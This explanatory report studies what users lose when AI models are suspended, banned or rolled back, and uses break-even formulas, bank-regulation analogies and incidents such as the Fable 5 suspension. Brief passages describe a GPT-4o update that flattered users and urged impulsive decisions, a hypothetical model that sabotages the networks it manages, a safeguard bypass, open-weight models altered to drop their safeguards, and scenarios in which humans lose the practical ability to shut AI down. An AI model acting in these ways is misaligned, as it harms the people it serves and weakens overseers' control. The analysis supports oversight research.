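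The loss in this case was unusually small, partly because users still had Opus 4.8, a strong and familiar substitute from the same company, in the same tool. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, so losing it mostly returned people to what they had used the week before. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some employees there regretted never getting to try it.

Only 27% of the developers' pull requests named Fable 5 after it returned, which suggests that Opus 4.8 was good enough for much of their work. The low share doesn't prove that people had stopped caring about Fable 5, because Anthropic limited its use until 7 July and had just released another model.

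### When Italy lost ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on privacy grounds at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. The ban removed a company's main product rather than one model among several. Italians could still use the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and early versions of Claude and Google's Bard. They could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

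*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported in April 2023 that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. This is the best-known estimate of the ban's effect, but it is out of date. It counted only software releases, which were rare, by developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of these developers' activity showed no significant change.

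*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), a later version, replaced that paper. It followed over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and found that Italy's ChatGPT ban had no significant overall effect on output. Italian developers did resolve roughly a third fewer reported bugs and requests than usual. Less experienced developers produced more without ChatGPT, and were about 10% more likely to record some output on each of the first two business days of the ban, though the effect then shrank. Novices may have produced more because ChatGPT in 2023 often gave them code with errors they couldn't recognise.

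Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban for longer and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. In their data, novices lost the most productivity.

They attribute the disagreement to timing, because Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only four working days on each side of the ban. Software takes weeks to design, write and review, so a four-day window could easily miss a gradual loss. A longer window also gives unrelated differences between countries more time to affect the results. The 6.4% figure seems the better guide to a month without ChatGPT in 2023, but the conflict over novices is unresolved.

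Investors reacted more strongly. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse on the stock market during the ban than less exposed ones, and that smaller firms suffered more. Share prices reflect fears about the future, including a longer ban or stricter rules, so the 9% does not measure work lost in April. Dependence on AI has grown enormously since 2023, which would make a similar ban more harmful, but substitutes have also become better and more numerous, which would make it less harmful.

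### When several providers fail at once

Losses stayed small in June 2026 and in Italy because users had working substitutes. A substitute is less useful if it tends to fail at the same time as the original. On 23 June, during the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic's Claude services had a major outage with errors and blank responses, according to OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services*. Developers who had moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 still depended on Anthropic.

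Using a second company as a backup helps, but companies share suppliers. On 23 July, some users of ChatGPT and products built on OpenAI's models had trouble for nearly seven hours. OpenAI traced the problem to an infrastructure provider, whose routine maintenance had mistakenly extended to extra network equipment. When traffic recovered, the provider's automatic defences against network attacks began to drop it, causing a second wave of errors.

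OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had service problems on the morning of 3 September. Anthropic reported errors in Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 at 6.23 a.m. Pacific time, and all three companies had fixed their problems by 10.05, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, said that a failure at its Memphis data centre had disrupted xAI's chatbot, Grok, and apologised to its other computing customers. OpenAI told Wired that a routing error had caused ChatGPT's problems, although some people had speculated that users switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded it.

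| Event in 2023 or 2026 | What users lost | For how long | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian ban, April 2023 | ChatGPT in Italy | About 4 weeks | Copilot, Claude, Bard, or ChatGPT through a VPN |
| Fable 5 suspension, June 2026 | Two Anthropic models | 19 days for Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 and other companies' models |
| OpenAI outage, 23 July 2026 | Some requests to OpenAI | Nearly 7 hours | Other companies' models |
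| Triple outage, 3 September 2026 | Some service from three companies | 2 to 3 hours each | Models from other companies, or manual work |

Providers that share a supplier can fail together, which makes one a poorer backup for the other. Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year, but if both rely on a data centre that is down 0.5% of the time, that rises to at least 44 hours. An analyst who treats the second provider as an independent backup would greatly underestimate the users' losses.

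A government can also restrict several models for the same reason. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Most people without Fable 5 therefore couldn't switch to OpenAI's newest model. If a model is dangerous because of what it can do, its closest substitutes may well be dangerous too, and officials may restrict them together.

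### How quickly the loss shrinks

The first day without a model is usually the worst because people haven't yet found an alternative. A simple way to represent this is to let the lost share of function fall by half every h days until only a lasting loss remains:

ℓ(t) = r + (s − r) × 2^(−t/h)

Here ℓ(t) is the share lost after t days, s is the share lost at the start, and r is the share still missing once everyone has switched. Suppose users of some other model lose 40% at first and 2% in the long run, with the excess over 2% halving every two days. Over a 30-day withdrawal, they lose the equivalent of 1.7 days of full function, compared with 12 days if nobody switched. About two thirds of the 1.7 days falls in the first week.

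Hua's developers switched within a day, since choosing another model in Claude Code takes little effort. A company that has built a product around one model may need weeks to test a replacement. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian developers averaged 6.4% less output over the four weeks of the ban, which suggests that the lasting loss isn't always close to zero.

People also adapt in ways that output figures don't always show. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without AI chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Some accepted lower standards in their writing, gave up on certain tasks or worked overtime. Others asked colleagues for help and found it more useful than the chatbot. Several said they understood their own work better. One student would not have taken part if a coding assignment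 had been due, so the study probably missed some of the worst disruption.

Some of the ten postponed work until the four days were over. A task done on Friday instead of Tuesday is only partly lost, and a score that counts it as entirely lost overstates the loss from a short outage. But a late task may be worthless if it had a deadline. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied share trading during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume fell significantly, and fell more for companies that had just published news, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). Investors who can't analyse an announcement while it is fresh have little to gain from analysing it the next day.

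Small investors seem to have been among those affected by ChatGPT outages. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that their trades normally followed the signals ChatGPT drew from company news, but followed them less closely during outages. Outages of a few hours leave users little time to switch to an alternative, so they mostly show the initial loss. Multiplying that loss by the length of a month-long shutdown would overstate the total.

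### A model that answers may not be working

Company status pages mostly show uptime, the share of time that a service responds. Uptime misses faults like that of the bank's credit model, which kept responding on time while its judgements got worse. Shelby compares this to "grey failure", the engineering term for a component that only partly works, and argues that AI normally fails this way. A model's supplier can change it without the customer noticing. Identical requests can also produce different answers, which makes a decline hard to confirm.

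During the June outage, some users of Claude models received blank responses, which a crude monitor could count as successes. In April 2026, a fault lowered the quality of Claude Code's work for several days while the tool stayed online. Hua mentions this fault as a possible reason why the merge rate fell by 4.1 points after one upgrade. That fall was larger than the estimated fall from losing Fable 5 altogether, though neither result was statistically significant.

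Safeguards can also replace a model's answers with another model's without lowering its uptime. On Terminal-Bench, a demanding test of programming agents, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points. Hua attributes the small gap largely to Fable 5's safeguards, which refused one run in five and passed the work to Opus 4.8. A monitor would record those runs as answered. The filter added in July sends more requests to Opus 4.8, so some users with full access to Fable 5 still lose part of what it can do.

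A better measure of function starts with correct answers and subtracts the damage from wrong ones:

F = a × [q − (1 − q) × u × c]

Here a is the share of requests that the model answers, q is the share of those answers that are correct, and u is the share of wrong answers that users fail to notice. Each unnoticed error does c times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The formula is a simplification because it leaves out any harm from errors that users notice.

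Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test of an early ChatGPT on 517 programming questions. It got 52% of them wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. If an unnoticed error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, F is 0.48 − 0.52 × 0.39 ≈ 0.28, even with perfect uptime. If it does more than about 2.4 times as much harm, F is negative, and users would be better off without the model. This is consistent with the finding that novices in Italy did better during the ban. Current models are far more accurate, but the same reasoning applies wherever mistakes do serious harm.

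A substitute that works well for programmers might not work for a hospital. Suppose the withdrawn model is right 98% of the time, the substitute is right 95% of the time, and users miss 40% of either model's errors.

| Cost of an unnoticed error | F with the withdrawn model | F with the substitute | Loss from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the value of a correct answer | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
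| 20 times the value of a correct answer | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The gap in accuracy is three points in both rows. The situation of a programmer who tests code before using it is close to the first row. That of a pharmacist who checks doses with the model may be closer to the second, and the pharmacist might do better to return to manual checks than accept the substitute. An analyst who measures function this way will count the same errors twice unless the harm side of a combined score excludes them.

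### The users an average hides

The studies of lost access described so far followed programmers, office workers, students and investors. Most of them could wait a day or accept slightly worse work. A hospital or an emergency service may not be able to do either, but including it in an average over all users barely changes the result. Suppose a model has a million users, and 999,000 lose 2% of its function while 1,000 lose all of it. The average loss is 2.1%. If those 1,000 users are hospital wards that rely on the model to catch dangerous prescriptions, the average gives almost no indication of the most serious loss.

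Security teams were the clearest example in June 2026, because the directive took away Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Glasswing's members were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software before attackers did. Anthropic says it finds such flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If so, its users had no equal substitute. The first American organisations to regain access had gone two weeks without it, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other partners in the US and abroad.

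Neither Anthropic nor Bove gives a count of the flaws that went unfixed in the meantime, so the size of this loss is unknown. It could be close to nothing if the teams already had a long list of known flaws to repair, or large if one undiscovered flaw let an attacker into a hospital network or a bank. The people harmed might never have used an Anthropic model, in which case a survey of Anthropic's customers would not find them.

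The new filter on Fable 5 also affects security workers most. Someone who checks code for vulnerabilities may trigger it every day, though developers of games or shopping sites seldom will. Moussouris told Axios that the Amazon researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that models need to answer them for defenders to keep up with attackers.

A November 2024 survey by British financial authorities, cited by Shelby, found that about three quarters of financial firms already used AI. Large general-purpose models, the kind a developer might withdraw, accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. A bank that uses such a model to draft emails can do without it for a week, but a bank that uses one to screen payments for fraud has to either delay payments or let more fraud through.

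An analyst can keep an average from hiding these users by calculating the loss separately for each important use and reporting the worst loss as well. The developer would need to know before an incident who those users are. Anthropic knew which organisations had Mythos 5 because it had approved them one by one, but it could not even tell which of Fable 5's users were American.

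## What changes when substitutes are weak

A hospital with no equally good substitute for its model will lose far more in a shutdown than a programmer who can switch to another model. But a shutdown also prevents more harm if attackers have no other tools to switch to. A simple rule with invented numbers can illustrate how to weigh these two effects, though no developer or regulator appears to use it.

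### A break-even rule

Let h be the harm that the model does each day while it runs, and q the share of it that is residual harm, which would occur even with the model switched off. Let u be the daily value of the work that depends on the model, and s the share of that value that substitutes recover. (These letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) A full shutdown prevents harm of h(1 − q) a day and costs work worth u(1 − s), so stopping is better when:

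h(1 − q) > u(1 − s)

Dividing by 1 − q gives the threshold, the daily harm above which stopping is better:

h\* = u(1 − s) / (1 − q)

Harm and work must be measured in the same unit, and choosing the exchange rate between them requires the same moral judgement as a combined score. Deaths and small chances of catastrophe need a separate entry, because a daily average hides them. The table uses u = 10.

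| Situation | q | s | Stop if daily harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and users both have good alternatives | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Attackers and users both have poor alternatives | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| The model itself misbehaves, and users have good substitutes | 0 | 0.8 | 2 |
| The model itself misbehaves, and users have poor substitutes | 0 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Attackers have alternatives, but users don't | 0.9 | 0.2 | 80 |
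| Users have alternatives, but attackers don't | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.25 |

If substitutes serve attackers and users equally well, their quality doesn't change the threshold of 10, because poor substitutes increase the service lost in a shutdown and the harm it prevents by the same factor. Substitutes may serve both groups about equally well for finding software flaws, since attackers and defenders need the same skill. This is less true of fraud, because a swindler can write convincing emails with almost any model, but a hospital can't check prescriptions with a model that nobody has tested for that purpose.

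If the harm comes from the model's own behaviour, weak substitutes strengthen the case for leaving it on. The threshold rises from 2 to 8 as s falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The contaminated drugs that American regulators let in are a similar case, because withdrawing a bad drug ends the harm it does, and the only question is what patients will take instead.

The threshold of 80 seems to permit great damage mostly because a shutdown would prevent so little of it. Nine tenths of the harm would continue without the model, so switching it off would sacrifice a lot of service to prevent the remaining tenth. The victims would gain more from measures that work against every tool the attackers use, such as fixing the software under attack.

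Errors in q matter most when q is close to 1. With s at 0.2, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the threshold from 80 to 160, and raising it to 0.99 makes the threshold 800. With q at 0.9, lowering s from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the threshold only from 80 to 90. A developer who wants to keep a model online therefore gains most by arguing that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and anyone checking the developer's figures should check that claim first.

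Both shares also change during a shutdown. In the earlier example, users' losses fell from 40% of the model's function to 2% as they switched. A one-day shutdown therefore causes a loss of 3.4, while the loss over a 30-day shutdown averages 0.57 a day. If the model's misbehaviour does harm of 1 a day, a 30-day shutdown is worthwhile, but a one-day shutdown is worthwhile only if it is long enough to fix the fault. In cases of misuse, attackers will also look for new tools during that month, which raises q and reduces the benefit of staying offline.

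### Six developers who each point to the others

The estimate of q depends on what the analyst assumes would be available without the model. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally prefers to measure marginal risk, the increase in risk that AI causes. But it notes that nobody has settled whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If the baseline includes them, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

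Suppose six developers offer equally capable models, and each model does harm of 10 a day and supports work worth 10. If one developer withdraws its model, 95% of the harm (q = 0.95) and 90% of the work (s = 0.9) move to the other five. The withdrawal prevents harm of 0.5 but loses work worth 1, so each developer can honestly conclude that its own model should stay online. If all six withdrew together, q might fall to 0.1 and s to 0.2. That would prevent harm of 54 and lose work worth 48, so stopping would be better.

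*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a similar "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises unnoticed because developers keep comparing new models with a baseline that is getting worse. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework formally allows this kind of comparison, letting the company justify a deployment by its marginal risk relative to competitors.

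*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests comparing models with what people could do without AI as well as with other models. It also points out that a developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but can't recall one after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If one of the six had published its weights, q would stay high even if the other five acted together. For a single shutdown, the analyst should use the q that attackers would face, including published models. The no-AI baseline is more useful to a government deciding whether to act against several models at once.

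### Scoring the Fable 5 suspension

Both shares were probably close to 1 when Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests. It is a Chinese model that an American order couldn't withdraw, so anyone who wanted help with that exploit could have had it throughout the suspension.

Hua's merge rates imply that s was about 0.985 for programmers' work, or 0.955 if the true effect of losing Fable 5 was at the top of the confidence interval. If u is 10 and s is 0.985, users lost about 0.15 a day. Over 19 days, that adds up to less than a third of one normal day's work.

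When both shares are this close to 1, the threshold is very sensitive to q. It is 1.5 if q is 0.9 and 15 if q is 0.99, and nobody can measure q that precisely. So we can't use the rule to tell whether stopping or continuing was better. But if the minor flaws in Amazon's report were the only danger, the wrong choice would have made little difference.

Nobody had these estimates on 12 June. That evening, Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a bypass. Anthropic didn't publish its full test results until 30 June, and Hua's study appeared in November. But officials had good reason to expect a high s, since the model was so new.

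If the bypass gave attackers the underlying model's full abilities, as officials feared, q would be low. Suppose it was 0.2, and attackers with those abilities would have done harm of 100 a day. Stopping the model would then prevent harm of 80 a day if the fear was right. Since programmers lost only 0.15 a day when the model stopped, a chance of about 1 in 530 that the fear was right would have justified stopping it. If substitutes had recovered only a fifth of the work, programmers would have lost 8 a day, and the chance would have had to be above 1 in 10.

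The main practical effect of weak substitutes is that officials need more evidence before acting on a suspicion, and early in an incident they seldom have much. Fable 5 was easy to suspend on little evidence because so few people had come to rely on it.

The loss from a shutdown depends on both u and s, and Anthropic's objection that the model had hundreds of millions of users concerns only u. A better objection is that Hua's study covered only programmers working in public. Suppose 2% of the value of the dependent work came from security teams whose substitutes recovered only a fifth of it. The total daily loss would roughly double, from 0.15 to about 0.31. Officials would then have needed a chance of about 1 in 260, which is still low, but most of the added loss would fall on the people trying to stop attacks.

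The bypass also gave little reason to withdraw Mythos 5. Its vetted users already faced fewer safeguards, so cutting them off did almost nothing to fix the flaw in Fable 5's protections. Officials had other worries about who could use Mythos 5, which would require a separate estimate of h.

Hua suspects that switching models caused so little disruption because developers mostly gave the model tasks that older ones could already do. The paper cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, in which more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. That explanation fits the evidence, but it suggests that s could fall over time. If the suspension had come after a year, some developers would probably have been using Fable 5 for work that Opus 4.8 couldn't do.

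A short suspension of Fable 5 was defensible on 12 June because it did most users little harm and officials still knew little. That defence weakened with each day that testing found nothing worse. The case for taking the precaution also doesn't excuse giving a company 90 minutes' notice without written details.

### How dependence protects a developer

The threshold rises in proportion to u, so if ten times as much work depends on a model, the model can do ten times as much total harm before stopping becomes the better choice. This doesn't by itself permit more harm per use. If each use does harm a and supports work worth b, the number of uses cancels out, and stopping is better when a(1 − q) exceeds b(1 − s).

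Wider use does protect a model from being switched off when harm doesn't grow with use. Suppose a model that occasionally sabotages the computer networks it manages does harm of 20 a day, q is 0 and s is 0.2. If the work that depends on it is worth 10 (u = 10), the threshold is 8 and the developer should stop it. The developer then sells the same model as a writing assistant to many more people, and u rises to 100. The threshold is now 80, so the model stays on, although the same networks suffer the same damage. The developer could avoid this result by switching the model off only for network management, an option an analyst would see by scoring each use separately.

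A developer also gains by being hard to replace. For a misbehaving model, lowering s from 0.8 to 0.2 quadruples the harm that the rule permits. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, describes why AI providers can be hard to replace. Few companies can build the largest models, and a customer who switches provider may have to retrain and re-evaluate its systems, rebuild engineering workflows and retrain staff. Many providers also bundle in analytics and developer tools that customers come to need. Most of this is ordinary business, and some of it is useful to customers, but a provider that made switching easy would weaken its own case for keeping its model running.

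Customers have a similar incentive. A firm that expects the authorities to keep its main model running has less reason to pay for a fallback. Without a fallback, the firm depends more on that model, which gives the authorities more reason to keep it running.

Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* compares OpenAI with the British East India Company, which Britain supported in the 1770s with subsidies and protective laws because its collapse would have damaged the empire's trade and administration. Leicht warns that AI developers who overplay their strategic importance could undermine support for AI more broadly. The comparison is about rescuing a failing company, but a government that had tied its plans to one developer would also hesitate to switch off that developer's models.

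### How regulators treat banks that are hard to replace

Governments rescued several large banks in the 2008 financial crisis because they thought the economy couldn't survive the banks' collapse. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, part of the international standards for bank supervisors, explains how such rescues can make the next failure more likely. If people expect the state to rescue a bank, the bank can take larger risks and its creditors have less reason to watch it.

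The committee responds by requiring the most important banks to hold extra capital to absorb losses. Under the version of the standard that took effect in December 2019, supervisors score each large bank on five equally weighted categories: size, international activity, links to other financial firms, complexity, and how hard its services would be to replace. The score for each indicator is the bank's share of the total for all the banks in the sample, in hundredths of a percentage point. The extra capital requirement starts at an overall score of 130 and rises with every further 100 points.

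The standard gives the example of a hypothetical bank that handles 5% of payments and holds 20% of the assets that banks look after for clients. Its overall score is 283, and it must hold extra capital of 1.5%. If the bank did not provide these hard-to-replace services, its score would fall to about 183 and it would need less capital. The break-even rule for AI models has the opposite effect, because it allows a developer that is harder to replace to do more harm before anyone stops it.

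The bank score measures only the damage that a failure would do and ignores how likely the failure is. A similar score for AI models would measure u(1 − s), the daily cost of a shutdown, before any incident occurred. A regulator could then set a limit L on that cost, and a developer would have to show that:

s ≥ 1 − L/u

With a limit of 2, a model that supports work worth 10 a day would need substitutes that recover 80% of it, and a model that supports work worth 100 a day would need substitutes that recover 98%. As more people came to depend on a model, its developer would have to do more to make it replaceable. But the limit could be impossible to meet for a model that does something no other tool can do, and a strict regulator would then keep a useful model from people who have no good alternative.

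American law also requires large banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, which set out how they could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way. The Federal Reserve (2025) published the public sections of plans from the eight largest American banking groups and 56 foreign ones. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports that regulators found no shortcomings or deficiencies in those plans. A comparable plan for an AI model would list the uses that people can't easily interrupt, name a substitute for each, and record how long it took to switch when someone last tried.

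The evidence that such plans work in a crisis is mixed. Swiss authorities had prepared one for Credit Suisse, working closely with foreign regulators. When depositors fled in March 2023, the authorities chose not to use it, according to *The failure of a global systemically important bank* (2024). Instead, the government issued emergency regulations to help a larger rival, UBS, take over the bank. The Financial Stability Board (2023), an international body of financial regulators, concluded that the planning had given the Swiss a workable alternative to the takeover. It said the takeover preserved financial stability but raised questions about why the authorities hadn't used the plan, according to BusinessLive's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

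So even when a plan makes a shutdown possible, officials may not choose it. The Swiss solution also left customers with one fewer large bank. Similarly, if all the users of a withdrawn AI model move to its biggest competitor, they lose little at first, but the competitor becomes harder to shut down if it later has an incident.

Regulators may also ask for less planning as memories of a crisis fade. Seay (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to more than halve the information banks must submit under one of its planning rules. The agency says shorter, more targeted filings would help it deal with a failed bank faster, which is plausible. The law firm Freshfields notes that the proposal leaves the living wills themselves unchanged.

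### When nobody can afford to switch it off

Dependence on AI can grow even when developers don't seek it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition could hand so much of the economy, culture and government to AI that people permanently lose influence over them. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that delegate. Once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in the skills to do it, which makes the handover harder to avoid. The paper calls this anticipatory disinvestment.

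This process lowers s in the break-even rule. Staff who remember how to do a job by hand are a fairly reliable substitute, since they don't depend on the same data centre as the model. As they retire or lose practice, s might fall from 0.8 to 0.2 over ten years. The threshold for a misbehaving model would then rise from 2 to 8, even though the model would be no safer and nobody would have decided to accept more harm.

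Kulveit and colleagues also explain why a simple limit on delegation might not last. The more value people give up under a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and countries that refuse to give up the benefits may become the most powerful. The paper quotes a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which people never manage to agree on when to slow down or shut down the technology.

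*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies this point to off switches. An organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper argues that what matters is whether people can still reverse the delegation in practice. Its definition of control therefore includes how much essential work relies on the system and whether there is a fallback that the fault would not affect. A second copy of the same model would keep the service running with the same fault.

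These arguments concern a possible future, and the evidence for them is mostly by analogy. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and so need less from their citizens. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including theirs, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. But governments sometimes interrupt it. In June 2026, the American government took a leading model offline within a day, which would be hard to explain if officials had already lost the ability to act. That model was only three days old, however, so withdrawing it was a weak test of that ability. A better test would be an order to withdraw every model from a major provider after banks and hospitals had used them for years, and no government appears to have tried that.

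### Making shutdowns survivable

Preparation can raise s before anyone has to stop a model. Gruetzemacher wants societies to prepare for emergency shutdowns of infrastructure, and adds that preparing might deter a hostile AI system, because a threat to cut networks or electricity is credible only if people could live through the outage.

Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though no government has acted on their work. Gruetzemacher also doubts existing emergency plans, since the public can't tell whether they would cope with a national loss of infrastructure, and considers preparation politically easier than slowing AI development. That seems right in principle, since few people object to spare food and power, but the lack of action so far suggests that governments find preparation easy to postpone.

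Similar preparation for an ordinary commercial model would be much cheaper, and the break-even rule gives a rough estimate of its value. Suppose a model supports work worth 10 a day and has a 10% chance each year of a 19-day shutdown. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.8 would save 6 for each day offline, or an average of 11.4 a year. Users should therefore be willing to spend a little over one day's worth of work each year on fallbacks, or about 0.3% of the value of the work the model supports in a year. That would pay for an occasional practice switch but perhaps not for a second system that is always ready.

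This figure leaves out the benefit to everyone else. Once s is 0.8, a developer or government can stop the model at a daily harm of 2 instead of 8, so people who never use the model are safer. The customers who pay for the fallback don't receive that benefit, which is an argument for requiring or subsidising fallbacks.

Making shutdowns less disruptive also has a drawback, because officials may then stop a model on a rumour. Frequent false alarms would lead customers to distrust both the model and the officials. This is a smaller problem than being unable to stop a dangerous model, but even with preparation, officials still need evidence before they stop one.

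### What dependent users are owed

Officials could ignore dependence, or give it less weight, so that developers gain nothing by creating it, but losing the service would still harm the people who depend on it, however that dependence arose. A patient whose hospital relies on a model had no part in the contract and may not know the model exists. If the hospital's checks fail during a shutdown, the patient's injury counts as much as one the model causes. Losses also count in full for people who could have kept a fallback and didn't, because poor planning doesn't make those losses smaller.

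Discounting dependence would sometimes do more harm than good. Suppose a misbehaving model does harm of 6 a day and its users have poor substitutes, so the threshold for stopping it is 8. Officials who count only half of the users' losses will use a threshold of 4 and stop the model, sparing its victims harm of 6 a day but imposing losses of 8 a day on its users. The policy might still be justified in the long run if it discouraged other developers from locking in their customers, but the losses would fall mostly on customers who were already locked in.

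A better approach is to count dependence in full when deciding whether to stop the model, and to make the developer bear the cost of that dependence separately. Bank regulators do something similar when they require extra capital years before any crisis. After an incident, the developer could also have to compensate the people the model hurts while it stays online. In the example, the developer would pay 6 a day, so being hard to replace would no longer let it avoid paying for the harm. Compensation is simplest when the model itself is at fault. Victims of misuse may never learn that a model helped the attacker, and even if they do, they will have trouble showing which model it was.

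## Restrictions, rollbacks and short stops

A developer that has to pay for the harm its model does will look for ways to reduce that harm without losing all its customers. It usually has several options, such as blocking the users who cause trouble, removing one feature, filtering some requests or restoring an earlier version. The break-even rule compares only a full shutdown with leaving the model on, so it can make a dangerous model look worth keeping in service when a less disruptive measure would have dealt with the danger.

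### From blocked users to full shutdown

The best-known list of these measures is in *Deployment Corrections* (2023). Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams sorted them into five groups: limits on who may use a model, how often they may use it, what it can do and what they may use it for, as well as shutdown. They expected developers to combine these measures. For example, a company might let outside auditors train a model further on their own data while denying that option to everyone else.

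The speeds in the table are rough, and they assume that the developer prepared the measure in advance.

| Measure | Harm it removes | Function it costs | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block particular users | Misuse by people the developer can identify, until they open new accounts | Almost none for others | Minutes |
| Keep only approved users | Most misuse by the public | All service for everyone else | Hours |
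| Limit requests per hour | Harm that needs volume, such as spam | Some of the heaviest users' work | Minutes to hours |
| Remove a feature or tool | Harm that depends on it | Work and products that rely on it | Hours |
| Add a filter | Harm from requests or answers that it recognises | Harmless requests that it blocks by mistake | Hours if crude, weeks if well tested |
| Return to an earlier version | Harm that the update introduced | Improvements in the update | About a day |
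| Full shutdown | All but the residual harm | Everything that substitutes can't replace | Hours |

An hourly usage limit can shrink a disinformation campaign, but it does little against someone who needs a single design for a pathogen. A filter on the model's answers suits that case better. Even modest restrictions can stop products from working. For example, if a developer reduces the amount of text a model can take in at once, any product that sends it longer texts will fail.

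Keeping approved users online is the most promising measure for hospitals and others that lack good substitutes for the model. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, a company limits requests per hour after people misuse its model, but exempts customers such as emergency services and energy firms. In another, the company cuts off its approved users too, because attackers might hack into their accounts. A company also has to draw up its list of approved users before an incident, which is why Anthropic couldn't keep Fable 5 running only for Americans.

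*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a later classification of companies' and governments' reported responses to AI incidents, which a language model extracted from 9,705 news articles. It separates restrictions on a system's features from restrictions on who may use the system or where, such as when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. But the category for features also includes taking a whole service offline, so we can't tell from its counts how often companies choose a partial measure over a full shutdown. The paper also doesn't measure whether any response worked.

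### Copies that nobody can recall

All these measures depend on the model running on computers the developer controls. A filter sits between the user and the model, and blocking an account works because every request passes through the developer's servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy without going through those servers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When an update to GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which has published weights and is downloaded more than three million times a month from the Hugging Face website. Users can switch off any filter that comes with such a model and train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Thousands of text models modified to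 disable their safeguards already exist.

The developer can still withdraw the download to make the model harder to find, or publish a repaired version. Neither step changes the copies people already have, and those who want to exploit a flaw have no reason to install the repair.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that if a released model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the wider ecosystem has to respond. *Deployment Corrections* points out that most large deployments run in cloud companies' data centres, so these companies could help to detect a harmful one and shut it down. They couldn't stop someone from running a copy at home.

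Developers of open-weight models have to weigh harm against service before release, because they can't wait for better information once they publish the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research on releasing models in stages, starting with partial access, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans.

### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update that the company rolled back in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April. The update had done well in tests and early users had liked it, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. It turned out to flatter people, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive decisions.

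By Sunday, OpenAI knew it had a problem. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company was trying to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

The quick measure was in place while OpenAI completed the thorough one, which seems a good pattern to copy. Users lost little, since they got back the version they had been using a week earlier. They also didn't have to wait for a repair; OpenAI was still testing fixes when it announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI gives no figure for how much harm either step removed, so the case is better evidence about the speed of these steps than about their effect.

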